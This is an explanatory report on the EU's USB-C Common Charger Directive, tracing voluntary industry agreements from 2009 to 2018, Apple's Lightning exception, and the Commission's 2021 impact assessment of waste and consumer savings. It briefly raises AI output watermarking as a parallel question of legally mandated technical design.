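# The EU's USB-C charger rule as a precedent for mandating technical design, from phones to AI watermarks

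## What the charger rule covers and how EU product law sets technical requirements

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022), known as the Common Charger Directive, requires mobile phones, laptops and eleven other kinds of portable device to charge through a USB-C port. It amends the Radio Equipment Directive, a 2014 law that products with a radio function must meet before a company may sell them in the EU. These products include phones, wireless mice and Bluetooth earbuds, which all send or receive radio waves.

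New phones sold in the EU now have a USB-C socket, whichever company made them. A seller who offers a phone with a charger must also offer it without one. A pictogram on the packaging shows whether the box contains a charger. A label gives the power, in watts, that the phone needs to keep running and begin charging, and the higher power at which it charges fastest. The label also includes the letters "USB PD" if the phone supports the common fast-charging method. For online sales, the pictogram and label must both appear close to the price, according to *Common Charger Directive (CCD)*, a guide from ComReg, Ireland's communications regulator. A buyer who already has a 20-watt charger can check the label to decide whether to buy another.

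### The parts of a charging system

In everyday speech, "charger" can mean almost anything between the wall and the battery, but four parts matter here. The port is the socket on the device. The external power supply is the block that plugs into the wall and turns mains electricity into the low-voltage direct current that a battery needs. The cable connects the power supply to the port. The charging protocol is the exchange of signals between the power supply and the device that sets the voltage and current.

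"USB-C" refers only to the shape of the connector and its pins, so a USB-C socket alone does not indicate how fast a device will charge. The USB Implementers Forum, an industry body, published the design in August 2014. The connector has 24 pins and plugs in either way up.

Power in watts is voltage multiplied by current. Basic USB-C charging runs at 5 volts and up to 3 amperes, which gives at most 15 watts. That is enough for earbuds but slow for a modern phone, and many laptops barely charge on it. Delivering much more power requires a higher voltage, which is safe only if the device can accept it. Under the USB Power Delivery (USB PD) protocol, the charging block uses a dedicated wire in the cable to send the device a list of the voltages and currents it can supply. The device requests one of these combinations, and the block switches to it. The latest version of USB PD supports up to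 48 volts and 5 amperes, or 240 watts.

Even when the USB-C plug fits, a device charges only as fast as the device, cable and charger all support. A basic USB-C cable carries 3 amperes at up to 20 volts, so a laptop that can draw 100 watts gets only 60 through it from a 100-watt charger. If a phone and a charger each support fast charging only through their own makers' protocols, and have no fast protocol in common, the phone falls back on basic charging at 15 watts or less.

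It is hard to say how often people run into such trouble. The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) cites a study of devices that the directive does not yet cover, such as drones, virtual-reality headsets and smartwatches. Over 60% of owners had at least once had difficulty charging a device with a charger other than the one supplied. The Commission partly blames products that have a USB-C port but do not fully follow the USB specifications. But the figure may also include owners whose plug did not fit, since only 4 of the 63 wearable devices in the study had a USB-C port.

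### The five requirements

The Commission's report groups the directive's obligations under five headings:

1. Every device on the list must have a USB-C port for charging.
2. A device that charges at more than 15 watts must support USB PD, and any other protocol that the maker adds must leave USB PD fully working.
3. A seller who offers a device with a charger must also offer it without one, a practice known as unbundling.
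4. A pictogram must show whether the box contains a charger.
5. A label must give the device's power needs and show whether it supports USB PD.

These rules have applied since 28 December 2024 to twelve kinds of device: mobile phones, tablets, e-readers, headphones, earbuds, headsets, portable speakers, keyboards, mice, digital cameras, handheld games consoles and portable satnavs. Laptops followed on 28 April 2026. Devices that cannot charge by wire are exempt, so a maker could in principle sell a phone that has no port and charges only wirelessly.

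The technical obligations apply to devices and largely exclude chargers. The European Commission's *Guidance for the interpretation of the Common Charger Directive* (2024) notes that the amended law does not define a "common charger". The law requires devices to work with harmonised chargers, which puts indirect pressure on charger makers to follow. From 14 December 2028, a separate EU regulation will require chargers for radio equipment to have at least one USB-C port and a detachable cable, with the available power marked at each port.

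Under the guidance, manufacturers may also add a second charging socket of their own design next to the USB-C one, but they may not fit only their own socket and include an adaptor. A phone may charge faster with its manufacturer's own protocol than with USB PD, provided that the extra protocol does not limit charging over USB PD. The unbundling rule does not cover cables, which manufacturers may still include. Nor does it require a company that sells a phone without a charger to offer the same phone with one.

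### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

A directive that names a connector is unusual in EU product law. Since 1985, the EU has regulated most industrial products by a method that leaves such details out of legislation. In *The 'New Approach'*, CEN, one of the European standards bodies involved, explains how the work is divided.

The legislators write compulsory essential requirements, which "define the results to be attained, or the risks to be dealt with", and leave the technical means to the manufacturer. For example, a law can require that toys for small children must not choke them, without specifying any dimensions. The Commission then asks a European standards body to work out the technical details, such as how small a loose part may be and how a laboratory should test for it. CEN does this for many products, and its sister organisation Cenelec for electrical ones. The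 finished document counts as a harmonised standard once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A harmonised standard is voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made according to it meets the essential requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. A maker that prefers a different solution may use it, but must then prove without the presumption that the product meets the requirements. In practice, following the standard is cheaper and more predictable.

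CEN contrasts this with the "Old Approach", under which public authorities wrote the technical specifications into the law itself. As of 2019 the EU still used the Old Approach for cars, food and cosmetics. Laws written this way need regular amendment as technology changes. When a law states only the required results, the standards can be updated without amending it.

The newer method is slow. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that a 2025 Commission evaluation found standards slow to arrive and the range of people drafting them too narrow. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Under a growing number of product laws, the Commission may also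 write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver. Industry groups dislike this because they want industry to keep control of standard-setting. Under a political deal reached in June 2026 on two proposals that extend the power, the Commission may act without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months.

One industry complaint in Ashton's briefing bears directly on the charger case. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants draft laws and requests for standards checked early, partly to keep legislators from handing political questions to standardisation committees. When a law does not specify a technology, a committee of engineers very often chooses it instead, and most of them work for companies with a stake in the choice.

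Enforcement is limited under either method. For many products, the maker checks its own work and declares that the product complies. The Common Charger Directive allows this for the port and the protocol. National authorities then inspect a small sample of what is on sale. In 2024 they inspected 102 products per million inhabitants across the EU, up from 82 the year before. With so few inspections, it helps if a breach is easy to spot. An inspector can see at a glance whether a camera has a USB-C port, but needs equipment and time to test whether it charges properly from other companies' chargers.

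### Design mandates and performance requirements

The distinction between design mandates and performance requirements goes beyond EU law. A design mandate is a legal rule that names the technical solution people must use, while a performance requirement states the result and leaves the solution open. Suppose a town wants the doors on apartment staircases to hold back fire. It could require every such door to be solid timber at least 44 millimetres thick, which would be a design mandate. If it instead required every door to withstand a standard fire test for thirty minutes, that would be a performance requirement, and a builder could meet it with steel, treated timber or a material not yet invented.

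The Radio Equipment Directive has regulated charging through both performance and design requirements. Its original text included an essential requirement that radio equipment in any class the Commission specified should work with accessories, "in particular with common chargers". This was a performance requirement and named no connector. The 2022 amendment moved chargers for the thirteen listed categories from that clause to a new annex, which names the USB-C port and identifies it by the number of a European standard.

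This changes the legal position of the standard. Under the usual method, a company can depart from a standard if it shows some other way that its product complies, but the annex removes that option. A company that invents a better connector may add it to its phones, but it must still include a USB-C port. The annex also cites particular editions of the USB standards, so it has to be amended when those standards are updated, a job the legislators delegated to the Commission. This is a milder form of the upkeep problem under the Old Approach.

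The rules for the label and the pictogram also mandate design, including a minimum size in millimetres, though few people would object to a government deciding how a label looks. The USB PD rule is less strict because it requires one protocol as a minimum and lets makers build on it.

One possible reason for departing from the usual method is that a fire door works whichever kind the neighbours have chosen, but a charging port is useful to the owner of several devices only if other makers have chosen the same one. A requirement to work with "common chargers" also depends on somebody having decided what the common charger is. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the directive's preamble that voluntary efforts since 2009 had brought charging devices closer together but had not fully met the EU's aims on convenience, electronic waste and market fragmentation. On that reasoning, a rule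 that stated only the result would have left the industry to agree on a common charger, which it had failed to do fully on its own.

The argument supports having a single technical solution, but it does not show that legislators are the right people to pick it, or that they will notice in time when a better one comes along. It therefore leaves open when a law should name the solution itself.

Some laws now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, which again raises the question of whether a law should specify the technical design. One way to mark output is a watermark, a signal built into AI-generated text, images, audio or video that a matching detector can find. A law can require only that the marks be detectable and let each company choose its method, or it can name a common technique so that one detector works on every company's output.

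## Voluntary agreements on phone chargers, 2009 to 2018

In 2009, phones on sale in the EU used about 30 different chargers, and a charger often didn't fit even other models from the same company. People replaced their phones about every two years, and almost every new phone came with another charger. By 2018, the choice had narrowed to three connectors: micro-USB, its successor USB-C, and Apple's Lightning.

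Phone makers agreed to a common charger voluntarily, but under pressure from the Commission. In March 2009, it told them to adopt one or face compulsory legislation, according to *Study on the Impact of the MoU on Harmonisation of Chargers* (Vencovsky, Fleet and colleagues, 2014). Consultants at Risk & Policy Analysts wrote the study after the Commission hired the firm to evaluate the agreement's impact.

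### The 2009 memorandum

Three months after the ultimatum, ten companies signed a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement with no penalties for breaking it. The European Commission's *Harmonisation of a charging capability of common charger for mobile phones* (2009) lists them as Apple, LG, Motorola, NEC, Nokia, Qualcomm, Research In Motion (the maker of BlackBerry), Samsung, Sony Ericsson and Texas Instruments. Four more, including Huawei, had joined by February 2010. Together the signatories held over 90% of the EU phone market. The Commission welcomed a solution "found on the basis of self-regulation" and no longer saw a need for legislation, according to InternetNews' *Apple, RIM, Agree With EU on Charging Standard*.

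The companies chose micro-USB, a small flat plug that fits only one way up. The agreement they signed, the European Commission's *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009), gives little reason for the choice except that some manufacturers already used micro-USB for charging. It covered only "data-enabled" phones, meaning those that could exchange files with a computer over USB. These phones needed a data socket anyway, and a micro-USB socket could also charge them.

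The signatories' main promise was that their phones would charge from any "common" external power supply, which delivered 5 volts at 0.5 to 1.5 amperes (at most 7.5 watts) through a micro-USB plug. It had to charge a battery from 10% to 90% within six hours, though the memorandum exempted some mismatched pairs, such as a weak charger with a large battery. The signatories also promised that every micro-USB charger they sold for phones would meet the common specification.

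These promises applied to new models starting one year after the necessary technical standards became available. The European standards bodies published those standards at the end of 2010, at the Commission's request. Companies could keep selling older models. A signatory could also depart from the agreement if it developed an innovation that the specification did not yet reflect, and it could withdraw altogether at any time with immediate effect. The memorandum was due to expire at the end of 2012.

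### The adaptor clause

Apple signed the memorandum but never put a micro-USB socket in an iPhone. Clause 4.2.1 allowed this if the manufacturer "makes available an Adaptor" between the common charger's micro-USB plug and the phone's own socket. The adaptor could be a cable, and the clause did not require the manufacturer to include it with the phone or provide it for free. European Commission officials later wrote in an internal briefing, *Meeting Mr Gwenole Cozigou, Director ENTR/F with (Apple)* (2012), that they had included the clause "in particular in order to accommodate Apple".

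In September 2012 Apple replaced its 30-pin connector with Lightning, starting with the iPhone 5. Lightning had eight pins and, unlike micro-USB, plugged in either way up. It also contained an authentication chip, which made it hard for other companies to produce accessories without Apple's approval. An iPhone 5 owner who wanted to use the common charger had to buy an adaptor for about €20.

When citizens and members of the European Parliament complained, the Commission replied that it could not interfere in a private company's pricing and that Apple was complying with the memorandum. In private, the briefing advised the official who was meeting Apple to ask for micro-USB sockets or, if that was impossible, an adaptor with every phone, but Apple agreed to neither.

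The exception covered few phones when the parties wrote it. Apple shipped about 10 million phones to the EU in 2009, about 4% of the total. By 2013 it was shipping about 29 million, or 14%.

### Results by 2014

Vencovsky and colleagues checked how more than 400 phone models charged and weighted the results by each maker's market share. They estimated that the share of data-enabled phones sold in the EU that met the terms of the memorandum rose from 80% in 2011 to 99% in 2013. The manufacturers' own figures for 2012 and 2013 were close to these estimates.

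However, these figures count every iPhone as compliant because Apple sold an adaptor. Of the 503 million compliant phones in use in 2013, about 83 million, or one in six, had no micro-USB socket. The vast majority of their owners had never bought an adaptor, so they could not use a friend's micro-USB charger.

It is also unclear how much of the convergence the agreement caused. Vencovsky and colleagues checked their results against an online database of devices, in which 95 of the 130 models from 2009 already had a micro-USB connector, before the common charging standard existed. By 2013 the figure was 1,012 out of 1,056. The database does not show whether a model was on sale in Europe or whether its micro-USB socket could charge it. The Nokia 3720, for example, used micro-USB for data and a separate socket for power. Still, the consultants concluded that the market was moving towards micro-USB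 charging anyway. They judged the European agreement at most a very minor factor in the same shift in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives the agreement more credit, saying it brought phone makers into line almost worldwide. The consultants' account is probably closer to the truth, since the agreement seems to have sped up and completed a shift that had already begun. Many smaller European phone makers switched to micro-USB without signing the agreement, which fits either account.

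The agreement did little to reduce the number of chargers. In 2009 the Commission had told the public that people would be able to buy phones without a charger, which should make phones cheaper, but the memorandum did not require companies to offer that choice. From 2011 to 2013, only 0.02% of phones shipped to the EU came without a mains charger. Consumers therefore kept paying for a charger with each phone. Manufacturers estimated that a micro-USB charger cost 20 to 30% more than older types, but the difference was small because an older proprietary charger cost about €1 wholesale.

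Some evidence suggested that buyers would have accepted unbundling. The British network O2 sold several models with a cable but no charging block. Before the trial, only 47% of consumers felt positive about the idea, but 82% of those who bought the phones did not buy a charger separately. These customers had chosen a phone from the scheme, so other buyers might have behaved differently. However, in DigitalEurope's *Study on the Common Charger 2.0* (2019), written for two industry associations, the consultants' firm later reported very limited consumer interest in a British pilot.

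People bought fewer replacement and spare chargers because they could reuse or share old ones. Vencovsky and colleagues estimated that the agreement prevented the sale of 6 to 21 million chargers over three years and saved 400 to 1,300 tonnes of raw materials. A Commission briefing published by EUbusiness put the waste from replacing chargers with each new phone at more than 51,000 tonnes a year.

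The memorandum expired on schedule, and companies extended it through letters of intent. Eight companies signed in April 2013, but only five (Apple, BlackBerry, Huawei, Samsung and Sony) signed in March 2014, for the rest of that year. DigitalEurope (2014), the manufacturers' trade association, estimated that the last letter still affected more than 90% of the European smartphone market.

### The gap in the 2014 directive

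EU legislators had meanwhile written the common charger into the Radio Equipment Directive, adopted in April 2014. In the preamble, they called for a "renewed effort to develop a common charger" and stated that mobile phones should be compatible with one. A preamble explains a law's purpose but imposes no duties. The binding requirements on common chargers and interfaces, in Article 3(3), applied only to equipment that the Commission named in a delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. DigitalEurope immediately pointed out that this allowed the Commission to regulate but did not require it to.

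It was also unclear how much the option would let the Commission require. An iPhone works with a common charger with the right cable or adaptor, so if the Commission could require only that phones work with common chargers, a delegated act might have left Lightning untouched. To eliminate Lightning, the Commission needed the power to choose the socket on the phone.

For several years the Commission acted as if it had that power. In a February 2016 briefing, *Meeting between A.I. Peltomäki and B.J. Watrous* (2016), the European Commission told officials to warn Apple that it would consider a delegated act if voluntary talks failed. In December 2018 the Commission still said Article 3(3)(a) empowered it "to impose harmonised solutions".

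By 2020 the European Commission was less sure of its power to impose a single charging interface. Its internal note *Common charger* (2020) considered asking legislators to amend the directive and strengthen the Commission's powers over the common interface. The 2021 impact assessment conceded that the existing power "does not explicitly state" that the Commission could impose a single one. Some members of Parliament suspected that the real obstacle was political. In a January 2020 debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Enotni polnilnik za mobilno radijsko opremo* (2020, Slovene edition), Kateřina Konečná wondered whether the Commission feared that upsetting Apple would upset the United States and lead to more tariffs.

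### Which end of the cable

While these doubts were growing, the Commission tried to negotiate a second agreement with manufacturers, this time around USB-C. They disagreed about what a common charger was. The 2009 memorandum required a common plug at the phone end of the cable, and many chargers then had a cable fixed to the block. By the mid-2010s most phones came with a detachable cable, so an agreement could standardise the socket on the block and let each company keep its own socket on the phone.

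Manufacturers argued for this at a March 2015 meeting attended by Apple, Samsung, Sony and Microsoft. According to the European Commission's minutes, *Réunion sur le chargeur "universel" avec Digital Europe* (2015), Apple demonstrated a single charging block with a choice of cables, one ending in USB-C and another in Lightning. The Commission's director-general asked whether the companies shared an interest in harmonising the phone connector. None offered to do so. They said a fixed connector would hold back technical progress, since the same socket also carried data and connected the phone to other devices. Apple added that it would have to redesign the iPhone completely if the law imposed USB-C.

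The industry's proposal had some merit. Most of a charger's electronics are in the block, and a cable is cheaper to replace. A family with one iPhone and one Android phone could share a block and keep two cables. But someone who forgot a cable would still have to find the right kind, and speakers or docking stations with a built-in plug would fit only some phones. Commission officials told the companies that the public and members of Parliament understood a common charger to mean a common connector on the phone.

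In February 2016 the Commission met Apple again and offered to let it keep Lightning if it put a free adaptor from USB-C in every box. Apple was reluctant, saying that this would increase the number of adaptors and create electronic waste, according to the European Commission's *Meeting of Apple's representatives with Deputy DG A.I. Peltomaki on common chargers* (2016). The officials' briefing for the meeting noted that Apple had shipped iPhones in China with adaptors in the box.

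### The 2018 memorandum

On 20 March 2018, Apple, Google, Lenovo, LG, Motorola Mobility, Samsung and Sony Mobile signed a new agreement, DigitalEurope's *Memorandum of Understanding on the future common charging solution for smartphones* (2018).

The 2018 agreement covered only wired charging of smartphones. It did not cover tablets, cameras or headphones, although the signatories wrote that USB-C could also serve other portable devices.

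The main commitment applied to new smartphone models and took effect within three years of signing, by March 2021. From then on, each new model had to be "chargeable through a USB Type-C connector or cable assembly". The word "or" meant that the USB-C part could be on the cable and not on the phone. The next clause accepted any phone that could charge through at least one of three cables:

- a cable with a USB-C plug at both ends;
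- a cable with a USB-C plug at one end and the manufacturer's own connector at the other;
- a cable from the older rectangular USB-A socket on a charger to a USB-C socket on the phone.

An iPhone with a Lightning socket complied because the agreement allowed a cable with the manufacturer's own connector. Apple had shown the Commission such a cable three years earlier. The agreement did not require manufacturers to include a separate adaptor in the box or offer one for sale.

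Another clause, which had no end date, allowed companies to keep selling models that complied with the 2009 memorandum, including those that did so only through an adaptor. In the last clause, the signatories stated that the agreement should not prevent innovation in phones, power supplies, batteries, interfaces or cables. They mentioned electronic waste as an area for improvement but made no commitment to sell phones without chargers.

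The Commission refused to endorse the agreement and gave its reasons in *Common chargers for mobile telephones and other compatible devices* (2018), which opened preparations for possible legislation. At least three connectors would stay on the market, companies could still add others, and people still could not use the same chargers and accessories with every brand. The Commission also saw no remaining technical case for proprietary connectors. In 2012 Apple could say that Lightning, unlike micro-USB, was reversible, but USB-C was reversible too, and the Commission considered it just as robust and capable.

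Some members of the European Parliament also objected, in a letter initiated by Róża Thun, a Polish member. The signatories complained that the agreement covered only smartphones and did not end fragmentation among them, European Interest reported. They concluded more broadly that in voluntary approaches, "vetoes of strong market players influence the outcome".

### How much voluntary action achieved

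Commission vice-president Maroš Šefčovič told Parliament in January 2020 that the voluntary approach had been "very effective" in reducing fragmentation. By then proprietary connectors accounted for only around 20% of the market, so he expected removing them to bring consumers limited benefits. DigitalEurope went further in a 2019 study, arguing that a voluntary agreement could move a whole market because companies that had not signed followed those that had. Manufacturers could also begin replacing micro-USB with USB-C without waiting for a change in the law.

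This fairly describes what happened to most phones, but "voluntary" needs qualifying. The companies signed in 2009 within months of an ultimatum, and they agreed on a connector that many of them already used, so the agreement required little change from most signatories. The Commission repeated its threat in 2016 while telling Apple that it still preferred a voluntary solution, and in 2018 it received a weaker offer.

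The members of Parliament who blamed a veto were right about the connector. An agreement that every large company must sign can go no further than the least willing one will accept. In 2009 the Commission secured Apple's signature by writing an exception for it, and the 2018 text again allowed Apple to keep its own connector. The other manufacturers at the 2015 meeting also defended their freedom to choose the phone's connector, but most of them were moving to USB-C anyway, so only Apple stood to lose a connector it controlled.

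Almost every phone still came with a charger, and Apple's resistance does not explain this. No signatory had promised to change the practice, and Vencovsky and colleagues found only three schemes in Europe that sold phones without a charger. By 2020 Commission officials had concluded that a common connector would not be enough without measures to separate the sale of phones and chargers.

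## The estimated costs and benefits of a mandate, 2018 to 2021

On 30 January 2020, the European Parliament voted 582 to 40, with 37 abstentions, for its *Resolution on a common charger for mobile radio equipment* (2020), which called for compulsory common chargers for all mobile devices. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it told the Commission to act by July 2020, according to Parliament's press release *Parliament wants binding rules on common chargers to be tabled by summer*.

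The Commission had already promised a proposal in its work programme the day before, as EUbusiness reported. The pandemic delayed the work, and the Commission published the proposal on 23 September 2021 with an impact assessment, a study of what several policy options would probably cost and achieve. The assessment drew on consultants' studies and on consultations that had begun in December 2018. In its forecasts, almost all the environmental benefit came from selling devices without chargers, and very little from a common connector.

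### The problem as measured

The European Commission estimated that about 20% of smartphones had a proprietary connector, as did 27% of tablets and 11% of handheld games consoles. Another 39% of mobile phones, mostly cheap ones, still used micro-USB. The Commission expected nearly all of those phones to be replaced by USB-C models by 2024 without a new law, so the iPhone was the main phone that a connector mandate would change.

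In June 2019 the consultants surveyed 5,002 people in ten EU countries. In the previous two years, 84% had experienced at least one problem with a phone charger, ranging from slow charging to a build-up of old chargers. The consultants also asked whether people had needed to charge a phone and found only incompatible chargers. This had never happened to 63%, and it had happened to 19% once or twice. Of those who had had any kind of problem, 15% said it had cost them money.

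The Commission's public consultation the same summer showed stronger feelings. It drew 2,850 responses, nearly all from private citizens. About three quarters of the EU citizens who responded called the situation inconvenient, and 63% wanted the EU to mandate a standard, while 31% preferred an industry-wide agreement. But anyone could respond, and people annoyed by chargers had more reason to, so the survey is the better guide to how common the problem was.

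People discarded about 11,000 tonnes of chargers a year. The Commission put this at 0.3% of all electronic waste, which seems too high. Its own estimate of about 20 kg of electronic waste per person, or roughly 9 million tonnes for the whole EU, implies a share nearer 0.1%. The average person owned three phone chargers and regularly used two.

The goals of convenience and less waste conflicted. In January 2021, Ipsos surveyed 5,010 people in six EU countries and found that 82% thought it important to get a charging block with a new phone. After reading about the environmental effects, compatibility, charging speed and counterfeits, 78% still did.

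### How the consultants made the forecasts

The forecasts came from a stock model, in effect an inventory of all the phone chargers in the EU. The consultancy Trinomics built the model, working with Ipsos and Economisti Associati, according to Trinomics' *Study supports new policy proposals on unbundling chargers from mobile phone sales* (2021).

For each year, the consultants added the blocks and cables that came with new phones and those that people bought separately, and subtracted those that people threw away, about 10% of the stock. They assigned each type of block and cable a weight, a mix of materials, a price and greenhouse gas emissions per gram. They multiplied each type's weight by the number added to estimate the materials used, and by the number discarded to estimate electronic waste. They counted a charger's lifetime emissions in the year it was sold.

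The model estimates outcomes with no new law, as a baseline, and under each policy option. An option's effect is its average difference from the baseline over 2024 to 2030.

The baseline included an increase in the average charger's weight from 57 grams in 2017 to 97 grams in 2023, because blocks were becoming more powerful and cables thicker. As a result, the baseline has 19,028 tonnes of charger waste a year, well above the 11,000 tonnes in the description of the problem. The percentages in the forecasts are shares of the 19,028 tonnes.

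Companies were also starting to leave out the charging block by choice. In October 2020 Apple and Samsung, which together had about half the market, announced that they would remove it from the boxes of some new models. The consultants expected 48% of phones to come without a block by 2023 and 54% by 2030, even without a law. A mandate could therefore eliminate only the remaining blocks, about 60 million a year.

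### The five options

The Commission built its options from three measures. The first required a USB-C port on the device. The second required USB PD, the common fast-charging protocol, and a label on charging performance. The third made unbundling compulsory. Each figure in the table is a yearly difference from the baseline.

| Option | What it required | E-waste (tonnes) | Emissions (thousand tonnes CO2e) | Consumer savings (€ million) | Industry turnover (€ million) |
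|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USB-C port | +155 (+0.8%) | +18 | 549 | −410 |
| 2 | USB PD and label | −50 (−0.3%) | −10 | 168 | −137 |
| 3 | USB PD, label and unbundling | −729 (−3.8%) | −136 | 2 | +166 |
| 4 | USB-C port, USB PD and label | −27 (−0.1%) | −8 | 720 | −547 |
| 5 | All three measures | −807 (−4.2%) | −147 | 211 | +30 |
| 5, broad scope | All three measures, on more devices | −980 (−4.4%) | −184 | 246 | +105 |

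The rows for options 1 to 5 cover mobile phones only. "Industry" means manufacturers worldwide plus distributors and shops. The last column, which the Commission called turnover, is closer to gross profit because the formula in its annex subtracts production costs. Under option 5 for phones, manufacturers would lose €241 million a year and shops and distributors would gain €271 million, because more people would buy their chargers separately.

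The Commission chose option 5 with the broad scope. Option 4 would have saved consumers the most money but left waste almost unchanged. Option 3 would have cut waste but saved phone buyers almost nothing. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2021), a majority of member states favoured option 5 and equipment manufacturers preferred no action. Trinomics called the case for change "finely balanced" and said the decision was ultimately political.

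The predicted gains per person were small. Divided among some 447 million people, 980 tonnes of waste a year is about 2 grams each, and €246 million is about 55 cents each.

Among the extra devices, the consultants had sales data only for tablets, headphones and cameras. The Commission assumed proportional effects for consoles and portable speakers. The consultants left laptops out of the estimates because they need much more power, and advised against including e-readers because they saw no benefit to consumers or the environment. The Commission also meant to exclude earbuds, some of which might be too small for the port, but the final law covers earbuds, laptops and e-readers.

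### Why the connector alone would increase waste

A USB-C cable is heavier than the cables it replaces. In the consultants' table of weights, a cable with USB-C at both ends weighs 45 grams, while one with USB-C at one end and Lightning at the other weighs 37 grams. The micro-USB cables used with cheap phones weigh 19 grams. A USB-C cable therefore weighs 2.37 times as much as a micro-USB cable, which makes it 137% heavier, not 237% as the Commission stated.

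The charging blocks would also get heavier. The consultants assumed that makers of cheap phones, once they had to fit a USB-C port, would supply a faster charger. A basic block weighs 28 grams, and the next size up, with the older USB-A socket, weighs 45 to 50 grams.

Lower cable sales would offset some of this extra weight. iPhone owners bought about 27% more separate chargers than other people, and the consultants assumed that this difference would disappear along with Lightning. They therefore lowered their estimate of separate cable sales by 4.8% (27% of Apple's 17.8% market share). This didn't make up for the heavier cables and blocks, so the net result was 329 tonnes more material a year and 155 tonnes more waste.

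The true increase might be larger, because owners of Lightning docks, adaptors and other accessories would eventually throw them away. The Commission said it could not estimate how much waste this would create.

Consumers would save €549 million under option 1, mostly from cheaper cables. In the model, a Lightning cable cost €25, compared with €14 for a cable with USB-C at both ends.

### Sixty-one fewer chargers for every hundred phones

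Selling phones without a charging block saves less than one block per phone, because some buyers buy one separately. In the 2021 survey, 43% said they would reuse a block they already had. The consultants assumed the other 57% would buy a new one.

Some of those purchases would have happened anyway, since people also buy spare and replacement blocks at other times. The consultants put this overlap at 31%. For every 100 phones sold without a block, the sum is:

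- 100 blocks disappear from the boxes;
- 57 buyers get a block along with the phone;
- 31% of those purchases, or about 18, replace a later purchase, which leaves 39 extra ones;
- the total number of blocks sold falls by 100 − 39 = 61.

Applied to the 60 million phones affected each year, this means roughly 36 million fewer blocks.

Owning fewer chargers does not necessarily save people money, because a block costs much less in a phone's box than in a shop. In the model, a mid-range USB-C block cost €8.40 in the box and €24 separately. If the phone's price falls by the full cost of the block, 100 buyers save €840 but then spend €936 on 39 separate blocks. They end up with 61 fewer chargers but are €96 worse off, and some of them also pay for a cable that comes with the separate block.

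The result is sensitive to the gap between the shop price and the wholesale price. The Commission wrote that the shop price was 2.2 times the wholesale price, but in its table the ratio is almost 2.9. At 2.2, the same 100 buyers would gain about €150 overall. With the prices in the table, unbundling on its own would cost consumers €291 million a year. Option 3 roughly broke even only because USB PD and better labels would lead people to buy fewer chargers.

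### Adding the connector to unbundling

For phones, option 5 adds the connector to option 3. This raises the estimated reduction in waste from 729 to 807 tonnes a year, and the estimated saving for consumers from almost nothing to about €210 million.

The waste figure is less reliable than it looks. The next table shows the change in yearly waste, in tonnes, when the Commission added a USB-C port to each of the other packages.

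| USB-C port added to | Phones only | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| No other measure | +155 | +280 |
| USB PD and label | +23 | +110 |
| USB PD, label and unbundling | −78 | +68 |

The connector increases waste in five of the six comparisons, all except the full package for phones alone. In the broad version that the Commission chose, unbundling without a common connector would have saved 1,048 tonnes a year, and adding the connector lowered the saving to 980 tonnes.

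USB PD also moves cheap phones from micro-USB to USB-C, so the forecast already includes the heavier cables before the connector rule is added. This explains why the increase shrinks from 155 tonnes to 23. It does not explain why the sign changes for phones and stays the same for the broad scope, a difference the Commission did not discuss.

The case for the connector therefore rested on its benefits to consumers. In the broad scope, it turned a loss of €35 million a year into a saving of €246 million. These sums cover only what people spend on chargers and cables. The Commission put no monetary value on the convenience of borrowing a colleague's charger or packing one cable for a trip, though inconvenience had been people's main complaint. Instead, it rated convenience with plus signs, giving three each to options 1 and 4 but only two to option 5 because many people would miss the charger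 in the box.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's criticisms

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the European Commission that checks the quality of impact assessments, discussed a draft on 16 June 2021 and gave its opinion two days later. The Commission listed the Board's criticisms and the changes it had made in the published version.

The Board's most serious complaint was that the draft had not shown the rules to be proportionate, meaning justified by their expected benefits. It singled out the connector, which it thought would bring consumers limited benefits and have negative economic and environmental effects. In response, the Commission added a column that combined consumer savings with the change in industry turnover, and explained that no option could do best on both convenience and waste. Option 5 is ahead on this combined measure, with a gain of €351 million a year in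 the broad scope against €238 million for option 3. But the column covers only money, so it does not answer the environmental part of the complaint.

The Board also noticed that the draft used consumer preferences as its main argument for a common connector but gave no weight to consumers' stated preference for a charger in the box. The Commission replied that manufacturers could still sell phones with chargers if they also offered them without.

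The Board asked why unbundling should be compulsory when the market was already moving that way. Some manufacturers had said in interviews that they would keep including chargers because customers liked them. The Commission feared that others would then start including them again to compete.

The draft was vague about how the chosen standards would keep up with technology and which version of USB PD the law would require. The newest version already allowed more power than the draft described. The Commission named two standards published in 2021 and said it would ask for the power to update them by delegated act. It expected the industry to keep developing shared connectors through the USB Implementers Forum. The Commission thus settled who would update the law, but it assumed that someone would still develop a better connector, which critics doubted.

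On several other points the Commission mostly added detail:

- The Board wanted to know how the rules would improve information for buyers. The Commission specified what the label on the packaging would show.
- The Board found the link to separate plans for regulating charging blocks unclear. The Commission explained that this law covered only devices and that both sets of rules should start at about the same time. In fact the rules for blocks will apply four years after those for devices.
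- The Board asked for options on the length of the transition period. The Commission said it would roughly match the lifetime of the products, so that manufacturers could make the changes as they brought out new models.
- The Board asked for more on competition, innovation and barriers to trade. The Commission added a discussion of each and argued that rules based on international standards are presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.
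- The Board wanted the cost to consumers of replacing adaptors, such as those for headphones or displays. The Commission had no precise data. It pointed out that iPad owners had reported no major inconvenience when Apple moved newer models to USB-C, and that many accessories had become wireless.

Finally, the Board asked for a test of the main uncertainties, including the share of people who would buy a charger separately. The published annex contains one, but its central results match those for unbundling alone. The Commission gave no equivalent range for option 5, which it recommended.

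### A larger estimate from ECOS

In July 2020, a year before the impact assessment, the environmental group ECOS, which specialises in technical standards, published a far higher estimate. *One Charger to Fit Them All*, by McAlister and Oldyrevas, set out the group's position that an ambitious policy could save 29,000 tonnes of electronic waste a year and 1.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The waste saving is about 30 times the Commission's estimate.

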